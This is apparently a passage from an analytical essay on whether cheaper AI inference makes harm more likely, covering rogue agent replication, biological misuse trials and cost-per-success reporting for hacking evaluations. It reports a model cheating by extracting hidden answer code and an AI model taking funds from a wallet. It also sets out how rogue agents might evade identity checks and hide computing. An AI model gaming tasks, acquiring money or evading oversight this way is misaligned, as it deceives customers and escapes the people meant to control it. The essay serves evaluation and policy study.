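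AI may be improving more slowly at the judgement a business needs than at coding. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

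Cheating also makes it harder for AI agents to earn money legitimately. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Customers who received work like that would want refunds. An agent working for a thief doesn't need to keep customers. The OpenAI research model that took funds from a poorly protected wallet in June did so without an employer or a bank.

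### How many copies an income supports

An agent that earns more than it costs to run can spend the surplus on copies of itself. Suppose each copy earns $2,460 a month and pays $2,160 to rent computing. By saving the remaining $300 each month, it can cover a new copy's first month of rent in about seven months. If the rent falls to $216 and earnings stay the same, each copy can start ten more every month. A price cut can therefore turn slow growth into explosive growth, but only while there is enough work for all the copies.

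The number of customers or victims probably limits the copies' total income. In that case, cheaper computing increases the number of copies but not their total income. If they share $10,000 a month, how many more can run depends on whether each copy has other costs, such as replacing accounts.

| Rent per copy per month | Copies with no other costs | Copies with $100 of other costs each |
|---|---|---|
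| $2,160 | 4 | 4 |
| $216 | 46 | 31 |
| $21.60 | 462 | 82 |

Other costs of $100 limit the number of copies to 100, however low the rent falls. Identity checks and account closures would therefore limit a population of cheap agents much more than one of expensive agents.

In METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes started from a much larger income. They estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $2,160 a month each, $200 million would keep about 7,700 machines running for a year. The three researchers found no decisive barrier to rogue agents reaching the scale of thousands or even millions of human workers. The agents might use shell companies to get round identity checks, or buy gaming hardware,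 and they might hide their computing in many small clusters.

The 5% share is the weak point, because agents would have to take it from experienced criminals and find their own money mules. Cheaper computing would do little to help them find mules. If agents did take that share, the same $200 million would pay for 77,000 machines at a tenth of the rent.

### When failure is cheap

The critic of Ord's argument concludes that cost doesn't limit automation any more than capability already does, so automation should arrive about when METR's trend predicts. The evidence supports this for a company deciding whether to replace an engineer on tasks that take a few hours. But a cost ratio measures the model's cost against a wage, and a criminal would compare that cost with the payoff instead.

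For a rich attacker, the 50% horizon also understates what a model can do. In the constant-risk model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes a 60-hour task once in 32 tries. If each try costs 3% of the $7,200 an engineer would charge, or $216, a success costs about $6,900. No company would bother with this to save so little, but a gang that expects $150,000 from the result would, particularly if it can't find a willing engineer.

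The other 31 attempts may also do damage. A failed intrusion can lock files, take a service offline or take up a week of a security team's time, and none of that adds to the attacker's costs. When an attempt costs thousands of dollars, an operator has a reason to watch it and stop it if it goes wrong. If three days of an agent's work costs $10, watching it costs more than starting again, so an operator might launch hundreds of agents and check only those that report success.

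An agent that nobody owns has no operator to stop it, but if it runs on rented computing, it stops when its money runs out. $1,000 of stolen cryptocurrency pays for two weeks of computing at $2,160 a month, or ten months at $100 a month. In ten months, the agent can fail many times and try again.

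## Biological misuse

Biology is a hard test for the claim that the price of running AI decides when harm occurs, because a model can supply only part of what the work requires. Someone still has to do the work by hand, in an equipped laboratory, with the right materials and usually after a lot of practice. A software agent that fails can start again for a few dollars, but a failed laboratory experiment takes days of work and uses up materials.

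### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. At random, 77 were assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no one to teach them. The tasks modelled a demanding kind of biological work that could be misused, but the materials were harmless. The AI models were among the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

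The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is wide enough that the models could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or raised it more than 2.5-fold.

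The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Some of the other results favour the models. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis pooling all five tasks, which the researchers planned only after seeing the data, suggests that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it has some confidence that there was no large effect. That conclusion is fair for any one novice, but even doubling a small success rate could matter if many people tried.

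The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. These steps would make the work harder for a novice working alone, but a patient novice could take much longer than eight weeks.

### What the questions cost

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the trial. If each question uses 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, 300 questions cost about $17 on Fable 5.2 and 33 cents on V4 Flash. The heaviest user in the trial used 1.4 million tokens, which would cost $56 at Fable 5.2's output price, though reprocessing long conversations could add to that cost.

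The 39 sessions total 156 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $3,120 of labour per person, excluding the laboratory, equipment, materials and safety staff. The table shows the cost per person divided by the share of people who completed the core tasks, with everyone's token bill set to that of the heaviest user.

| Change | Tokens per person | Labour per person | Share who finish | Cost per person who finishes |
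|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $56 | $3,120 | 5.2% | $61,100 |
| Free tokens | $0 | $3,120 | 5.2% | $60,100 |
| Better advice doubles the completion rate | $56 | $3,120 | 10.4% | $30,600 |
| Same, from a model that costs ten times as much | $560 | $3,120 | 10.4% | $35,400 |

These sums cover practice tasks in a laboratory that somebody else paid for, so they don't measure the cost of a weapon. Nearly all the spending falls under the profit condition's other costs, most of which recur with every failed attempt. Free inference would save less than 2% of the spending, and an even smaller share if the laboratory costs were included. A novice would gain far more by paying ten times as much for a model whose advice doubled the chance of finishing.

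On the one core task with enough successes to analyze, people who used more tokens were not significantly more likely to succeed. This is only weak evidence that heavier use doesn't help, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

Lack of practice or misleading advice from the models may explain why so few people finished. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for evidence in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One core task began with a planning decision that people could make entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group got this decision right, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main difficulty.

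The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. Among them, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%. The mid-2025 models had given bad advice that 2026 models no longer give, so a repeat of the trial might well find a bigger benefit. Still, 17 of the 29 failed, and this was only one of three tasks they had to complete.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on the inexperience of would-be attackers, since basic laboratory skills may be enough for some kinds of misuse. One result of the trial supports this argument: 55% of the internet group succeeded at the easiest core task without AI, far more than the researchers had expected. But more than 80% of both groups failed at the other two core tasks, so inexperience was a serious obstacle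 for at least part of the work.

If either critique is right, novices become more dangerous as models give better advice or as the novices get more practice, and cheaper tokens don't cause either change.

### Knowledge is already cheap

Models do much better on tests that need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and found that AI helped substantially. According to Scale Labs, which took part in the study, novices with AI outscored trained experts on several of the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on a test of difficult virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221.

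A few hundred such questions cost a few dollars or tens of dollars, so anyone who can rent a laboratory can already afford the answers. But models lack judgement about real experiments. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real research projects and asked them what to do next. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. They could interpret earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to use it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that the tidy images and charts in older tests can miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work.

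### Large budgets for design work

The argument that price matters is stronger for design work, where a team may want thousands of candidates instead of a few hundred answers. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) describes a legitimate example from Anthropic, in which Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. Scientists tested 211 of them in a laboratory, and 17 worked as intended.

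The laboratory tested 211 designs, about one in every 1,500 generated. At a tenth of the token price, the same money would buy around 3 million designs, but the laboratory could still test only 211. The extra designs would help only if the model could pick out better ones to test. In that case, the 8% success rate would rise, and cheaper inference could replace some laboratory work.

Price may matter more for work done entirely on a computer. Some developers keep specialized biological AI tools closed, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that general-purpose agents could undermine this precaution by rebuilding a tool from its published description, and introduces a test to measure whether they can. Someone attempting this could run many agents and keep the best result. Running a hundred agents for three days, at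 the rate of use assumed for the long-running agents above, would cost about $46,000 on Fable 5.2. A tenfold price cut would save $41,400, which could make the attempt affordable for a small group. But if that group also needed five scientists at $150,000 a year to use the tool, their salaries would cost $750,000 a year.

### Thresholds for novices and experts

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports published with its new models, set separate thresholds for helping novices and for replacing experts. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarce skills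 are now the main barrier to developing new weapons.

Neither definition includes the cost of the model's help. CB-2 assumes ample money, and a CB-1 novice needs so few tokens that nearly anyone could pay for them.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it concedes that it is hard to be sure. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts that model in the same category. The novice trial doesn't contradict these decisions, because it used models more than a year older and couldn't rule out a moderate benefit even from those.

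Anthropic judges that no Claude model has reached CB-2. Its reasons for Mythos 5.1 include the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. However, in one exercise on a defensive problem, graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from general biologists' plans when both groups had help from the model. Anthropic also said its decision on the earlier Mythos 5 was much less clear than previous ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

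In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that the Mythos 5.1 decision depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the newer Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but doubts that such evaluations would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from a 16-hour planning exercise in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days.

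On that estimate, the model's price is also far too low to matter to experts. Fifteen eight-hour days of expert time at $150 an hour cost $18,000. An agent working for 16 hours at the same rate of use as before would cost about $100. Even at a hundred times that price, it would cost less than the experts' time.

### Actors for whom money is no obstacle

Governments and other rich groups can pay for laboratories, staff and any number of tokens. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that makes a similar distinction between lone attackers and states. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries have to rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme.

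These actors are a good reason to worry about biological misuse, but not about falling prices, because they could already afford last year's prices. Access limits them more than price does. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two versions have the same price, although Mythos has looser restrictions on biology. Customers must pass Anthropic's vetting to get Mythos, and can't avoid this by paying more.

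### What would show that price had begun to matter

For novices, the main obstacle is a lack of practical skill. About 94% of the people in the trial did not finish, even though they were given a laboratory and materials. Outside the trial, novices would also have to obtain the materials, but we can't tell from the results how much harder that would make the task. Well-funded teams are limited by expert judgement and by their capacity to test ideas in a laboratory.

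Automation could change this by letting people order lab work from a computer instead of doing it by hand. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory where AI agents plan experiments and operate the instruments. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built it, prepared and restocked its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations did not involve cells or animals, and they did not test whether a novice could do dangerous work. If such laboratories needed little human help, tokens would make up more of the cost of each attempt and labour less.

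A new trial could test the effect of price by giving novices the same 2026 model and harmless tasks, and randomly assigning them usage budgets of $10, $100 or $1,000. If the completion rate rose steeply with the budget, price would be holding novices back. If people with $10 did as well as people with $1,000, cheaper tokens would make no difference to them. With $3,120 of labour per person, a $1,000 budget would make up 24% of the cost of an attempt, and a tenfold cut in token prices would reduce that total cost by 22%.

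## Whether safety evaluations should report cost

Irregular proposed reporting the expected cost per success and illustrated this with two results from its own hacking tests. In one test, a leading model exploited a badly used encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 per run. In the other, the model had to move from machine to machine through a network and exploit a recently published flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 per run. Dividing the cost per run by the success rate gives $224 per success for the first task and $965 for the second.

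A success on the second task costs more than four times as much as one on the first, but someone who saw only the success rates would probably conclude that the second task was easier and that the model could hardly do either. Irregular argues that testers should treat tasks with such manageable costs as practically solved. That goes too far, because it leaves out the payoff. If access to a hacked online shop sells for $200, as in the earlier example, a success on either task would cost more than it earned.

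The two figures are also less precise than they look. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If the second rate came from that result, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from $190 to $38,000.

Cost figures also depend on the tester's choices, such as when to stop a run. On the network task, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal. Failed runs went on much longer, up to a limit of 1,000 steps, and must have cost about $42 each. If every success came within the first $10 of spending, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would pay about $240 per success, a quarter of the published figure.

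### What larger budgets reveal

Testers used to keep runs short because longer ones rarely changed the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reports that this stopped being true of the best models around November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Even at that limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

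AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. If the success rate rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget, each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 percentage points. The table assumes that every attempt uses its whole budget, at 20 cents per million tokens, or $10 for 50 million.

| Token budget | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
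|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | $0.40 | $8.00 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | $0.60 | $7.40 |
| 5 million | 12.1% | $1.00 | $8.30 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2.00 | $11.40 |
| 50 million | 30.0% | $10.00 | $33.30 |

The cost per success is lowest with a budget of about 3 million tokens per attempt, though the model still fails more than nine times in ten at that budget. AISI and Irregular found a similar low point in their own data, between budgets that cut off too many successes and budgets that waste too many tokens. An attacker who can retry freely would choose a budget near the low point, while one who gets only a few tries would pay for long runs.

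That choice works only if short runs sometimes succeed. On the tasks that models solved only with more than 10 million tokens, an attacker who kept buying 3-million-token attempts would probably fail every time. Testers therefore need to look for each task's low point separately, because an average over many tasks can hide the ones that need long runs.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, measured how the token budget affects the length of task a model can handle. Its time horizon is the human time for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, a stricter measure than METR's usual one. For the best models, this horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend from one model to the next over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a tester who used only the smaller one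 would have underestimated both the models' capability and the speed of progress.

One reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to finish a task rose with the time a skilled human would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

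It is less clear how steeply the need for tokens rises with task length. AISI's fitted trend implies that a task 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. But AISI also says tasks that take a human a minute need thousands of tokens and tasks that take an hour need millions, which suggests an increase closer to a thousandfold.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against treating all of this as ability gained by using more tokens, since longer tasks take people more hours too. The post argues for judging a model's cost as a share of human pay, and for asking whether a gain uses up the gap between the two, which can be used only once. At $120 an hour, 14 hours of expert work would cost $1,680, compared with about $10 for the average AISI run. By that comparison, the small budget mainly stopped the models before they could finish,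 and the larger one was still cheap.

These curves also show how falling prices raise success rates. If token prices fell thirteenfold, the average yearly drop that Roodman and Bye found, the same money would buy 3.7 more doublings of the token budget. At 5.4 percentage points per doubling, the success rate would rise by 20 points. The attacker in the example who spends $10 an attempt would succeed 50% of the time instead of 30%, even if newer models were no better at the task.

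### An attacker with $10 million

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI who helped develop its reasoning models, thinks that even AISI's budgets are far below what the most dangerous users could spend. In a Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) says that safety evaluations typically run on less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. In a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposes publishing curves of performance against computing and rewriting company safety frameworks to account for heavy use.

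Nobody can afford to test every model at $10 million a task, so Brown wants evaluators to measure the curve up to some spending limit and extrapolate to higher spending. In an interview on the No Priors podcast, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown said there had been little research on how to do this.

Projecting success rates to larger budgets would be difficult. Going from $100 to $10 million means doubling the budget almost 17 times. If success rises by 1 point with each doubling, the total gain is about 17 points, but at 3 points per doubling it is about 50. Testers with a few dozen runs could easily confuse the two rates. The trend also can't stay on a straight line. In AISI's example, the line would reach a 100% success rate at about $82,000 an attempt, so the trend must flatten before then.

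A state could also spend the money on many short runs. At $10 an attempt, $10 million buys a million attempts. That gives a 63% chance of at least one success even if only one attempt in a million works. No ordinary test would detect a rate that low. This strategy applies when the attacker can retry in private, as when searching a copy of a program for flaws. On a live network, defenders would notice long before the millionth attempt.

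Brown also regards expensive tests as an early warning, since something that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. At the average rate that Roodman and Bye measured, that 10,000-fold fall would take about 3.6 years, and the longer wait makes the warning more useful.

Some tests may be impossible to shorten. Brown points out that the only certain way to learn what an agent will do after running for a month is to run it that long. Developers now release models more than once a month, so the model might no longer be their newest by the time such a test ended.

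### Where more tokens stop helping

Performance doesn't always keep rising with spending. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's July post, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, comparing the usual budgets with larger ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
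|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

HealthBench is the clearest case of levelling off, because a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. The two small gains in software are weaker evidence of this, because testers already use large budgets there and the budget increase was less than twofold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems, and solving one more would add over 8 points.

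Feedback may explain much of the difference between benchmarks. A model can run a program and see whether it works, but it can't tell whether a doctor would approve of its advice. On HealthBench, splitting the same tokens among ten separate attempts raised the share of cases with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%, but somebody still has to recognize the good answer. In hacking, running an attempt often shows whether it worked, which is a reason to expect extra spending to help attackers more than the HealthBench result suggests.

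Agents may gain less from each extra token even while they keep improving. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their work kept getting better, but after a point, continuing a run improved it less than starting a new one. An attacker who reached that point would do better to abandon the attempt and start again.

Spending more can also fail to improve results. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes one web-browsing agent that cost $1,577 to test and got 40% of its tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. The agents used different models and software, so the comparison doesn't show that using more tokens lowered accuracy. But the article also reports that, on a large public leaderboard of agents, asking models for more reasoning lowered accuracy in most runs.

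Curves that level off can be misleading, too. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, recalls that researchers who saw early results on a test of AI research expected the curves to bend soon, but the curves kept rising as more data came in. On another test, some agents stopped after two to four hours although they had ten. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues found that when models got no feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, and few runs used up their tokens. An attacker with better software around the model might get more out of the unused budget.

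METR (2026) suggests a sensible rule for choosing what to report. If a model's score hardly changes with spending, one score at a reasonable budget is enough. If the score keeps rising, the report also needs to include some measure of how much it improves with more spending. A tester has to try at least two budgets to know which case applies.

### What developers publish

Some system cards already report cost. According to Irregular, Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the average cost of a trial and of a successful trial on CyberGym, a test of whether models can reproduce known software flaws. In a separate post, Anthropic says that the model reproduced 28.9% of the flaws with a limit of $2 per flaw. With 30 tries at each flaw, costing about $45 per flaw, it reproduced 66.7%.

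The post rightly calls $45 quite low, but the average doesn't show how much more the later successes cost. At the $2 limit, each success cost at most $7. Going from $2 to $45 raised the success rate by 38 percentage points, or about $114 for each additional flaw. A criminal who can use any flaw would stop at $2 and move on to another program, while one who needs a particular flaw might be willing to pay the rest.

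OpenAI included Irregular's measure in its system card for GPT-5.2. On average, a success cost $3.70 in simulated network attacks, $10.80 in finding and exploiting flaws, and $12.90 in avoiding detection. But these averages cover only challenges that the model solved at least once. If nine challenges cost $10 per success and the tester spends $1,000 on a tenth that the model never solves, the average is still $10. Readers need to know how much the testers spent on the unsolved challenges, because those challenges show the model's limits.

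Another part of the same card gives even less information than a success rate. OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each of nine simulated network attack scenarios and marked a scenario as passed if any run succeeded. A model that succeeds once in 16 tries gets the same mark as one that succeeds every time, although its cost per success could be 16 times as high.

The more recent publications describe stronger models but don't all give prices. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra turned recent browser flaws into working attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far fewer output tokens. It doesn't give the cost of an attack, which can't be worked out from output tokens alone because they leave out the text that the agent rereads. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, but this summary compares scores rather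 than costs.

OpenAI's thresholds don't specify a price either. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level, as Astra did, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model would qualify whether it did this for $50 a flaw or $5 million. The word "scaling" implies that cost matters, but testers have to decide what price is low enough. On No Priors, Brown made the same complaint about company frameworks in general, though he added that some do better than others.

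Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has used a threshold based on cost. In the February 2025 version, a model reached the threshold if it could help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more. In the September 2025 version, the help instead had to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The older threshold was easier to test, at least in principle, and a model could reach it after release just because its price fell. The newer one covers attacks that become more harmful without becoming cheaper, but it requires an estimate of harm, which is harder to measure than spending on tokens.

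The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to draw out at least as much capability from a model in testing as the relevant attackers could, for example by adjusting how much computing the model may use. The test therefore has to account for the attackers' budget, though the Code doesn't give a figure for it.

### What a zero is worth

Cost per success can't be calculated when there are no successes, but a tester can still give a lower limit. A model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 3%, which is the value of *p* at which the chance of failing every time, (1 − *p*)^100, drops to 5%. At $2 an attempt, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that a success costs more than about $67.

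The same reasoning gives a simple rule for any large number of failures. After *n* of them, the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. With a cost of *c* per attempt, the lower limit on the cost per success is

*c* / (3/*n*) = *nc*/3,

or a third of the total spent. To show that an attack costs more than $10,000 per success, a tester has to spend about $30,000 without succeeding. A budget of $100 can rule out only costs below about $33.

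Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model averaged 80% on isolated tasks in one category but completed none of the longer scenarios, which required it to combine many steps into one network attack. If Irregular spent $300 on a scenario, the failures would show only that completing it costs at least $100. If it spent $30,000, completing the scenario would cost too much for most criminals, at least with the same software and budget per run.

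That last condition matters because the rule assumes that all attempts are alike and that an attacker would make the same kind of attempt. A hundred failures at 10 million tokens are weak evidence about runs of 50 million, since AISI's models solved some tasks only with the larger budget. A tester with $1,000 therefore has to choose between many short runs, which give a firm limit only for short runs, and fewer long ones, which might reveal an ability that the short runs would miss.

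### Old prices and better-equipped attackers

The easiest objection to a dollar figure is that it soon goes out of date. If costs fell thirteenfold a year, Irregular's $965 would become $74 after one year. Irregular suggests either repeating the tests or reporting token counts beside the dollar costs so that readers can apply new prices.

A single token total isn't enough for this, because prices differ so much by token type. AISI's runs had a limit of 50 million tokens and cost about $10 on average, but 50 million output tokens would cost $2,000 at Fable 5.2's price. The report should list new input, reread text and output separately. Even then, newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task, so the old counts give only a rough upper limit on what a later attacker would pay.

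Attackers may also have better or worse software than the tester. Hugging Face cites a study in which the cost of identical tasks differed 33-fold between agent set-ups, which is more than the average yearly fall in prices. Irregular recommends allowing a margin for such differences. With a tenfold margin, testers would treat the $965 task as one that a skilled attacker could do for about $97. The size of the margin is a judgement, but testers who leave it out are assuming that no attacker will use the model better than they did.

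A report on a new model should include at least one cheap older model for comparison, because the best model may not be the cheapest way to succeed. On one benchmark, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that models with about a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times as many tokens for the same score. Under the rule of thumb that the price per token grows with the square root of training compute, the smaller model would cost about three times as much per success. On easy tasks, though, it might cost less.

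### Targets that defend themselves

Irregular's warning about single-target attacks applies to its own network task. The published $965 is a poor guide both for an attacker who can risk only a few tries and for one with unlimited tries. Five tries would give an attacker a 19% chance of success, regardless of budget. An attacker with unlimited tries would need about 71, costing roughly $2,850, to be 95% sure of at least one success.

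Irregular therefore presents the measure as an addition to the success rate. OpenAI gives a related reason for measuring how often GPT-5.2 succeeds on its first attempt, which is that defenders can look for the pattern repeated attempts leave. Readers can answer both kinds of question if they have both figures, and a report that gives the number of attempts and successes contains almost everything needed to calculate either figure.

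A harder problem is that most test networks have no defenders. OpenAI warns that its simulated networks have fewer distractions than a real network and lack the monitoring that could interrupt a model. An active defence would lower the success rate and might make each attempt longer, so the cost per success measured without one is too low by an unknown amount. Testers could measure the difference by running the same task with and without someone watching the network, though paying that person could cost far more than the tokens.

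### The bill for testing

Larger budgets and more repeats make evaluations expensive. Hugging Face reports that the public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, less than $2 each. Doing every run eight times to get reliable results would cost about $320,000. Universities, journalists and some government institutes can't pay that for every new model, so the companies that build the models might be the only ones able to check them.

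This is a good argument against running every test at the highest budget, but not against reporting cost. Testers already know what they spent on their runs, and publishing the figure costs nothing. The expense comes from measuring rare successes precisely. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a tester needs about 1,500 attempts to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. At AISI's average of $10 a run, that is $15,000 for one task.

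Few tasks need that much. Running AISI's suite of 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, would cost about $3,550 per model. A tester could then spend more on the tasks where the model failed every time or succeeded only with the longest runs, because a larger budget is most likely to change the conclusion there. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even a $500,000 evaluation would add only 0.5% to 1% to that cost. A developer can easily afford that, but an outside group would need the developer or a government to pay.

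AISI is trying to reduce the cost of evaluations in two ways. It is working out how large a budget has to be before more computing stops helping models complete harder tasks, and it is developing methods to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. These forecasting methods would also provide the missing part of Brown's proposal. Someone still has to pay for a few very long runs to test the forecasts.

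### What a useful report would contain

A useful report would give results for each dangerous task at several budgets, with the number of attempts and successes, the average cost and the total spent. The table shows how this might look for an invented hacking task, with 100 attempts at each budget.

| Token budget | Successes | Average cost per attempt | Total spent | Cost per success (95% interval) |
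|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0 | $0.50 | $50 | above $17 |
| 10 million | 2 | $1.95 | $195 | $98 ($28 to $800) |
| 50 million | 12 | $9.20 | $920 | $77 ($46 to $145) |

Reporting only the first row's success rate would suggest that the model can't do the task. The second row shows that it can, but with only two successes, the cost is very uncertain. The third row has both the highest success rate and the lowest estimated cost, so the testers should try a still larger budget before claiming to have found the lowest cost.

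Beside the table, the report would give the date, the prices and the number of tokens of each type, so readers can update the costs. It would describe the software around the model, state whether the model could check its own work, and give a cheaper model's results on the same task. It would also list any costs besides tokens, such as rented machines or the hours staff spent helping.

Evaluators also need to say which attackers they have in mind. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets show what rich attackers could do, while results at low budgets show what everyone else could do. For a single break-in to a guarded network, the relevant figure is the success rate in a handful of tries. With ten tries at the largest budget in the table, an attacker would have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 18% at the middle budget.

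For crimes against many targets, readers can compare the cost per success with what an attacker would earn from each success after other expenses. An attacker who breaks even at $90 per success would expect to lose money with runs of 10 million tokens and to make a small profit with runs of 50 million. If token prices fell by half, both run lengths would be profitable.
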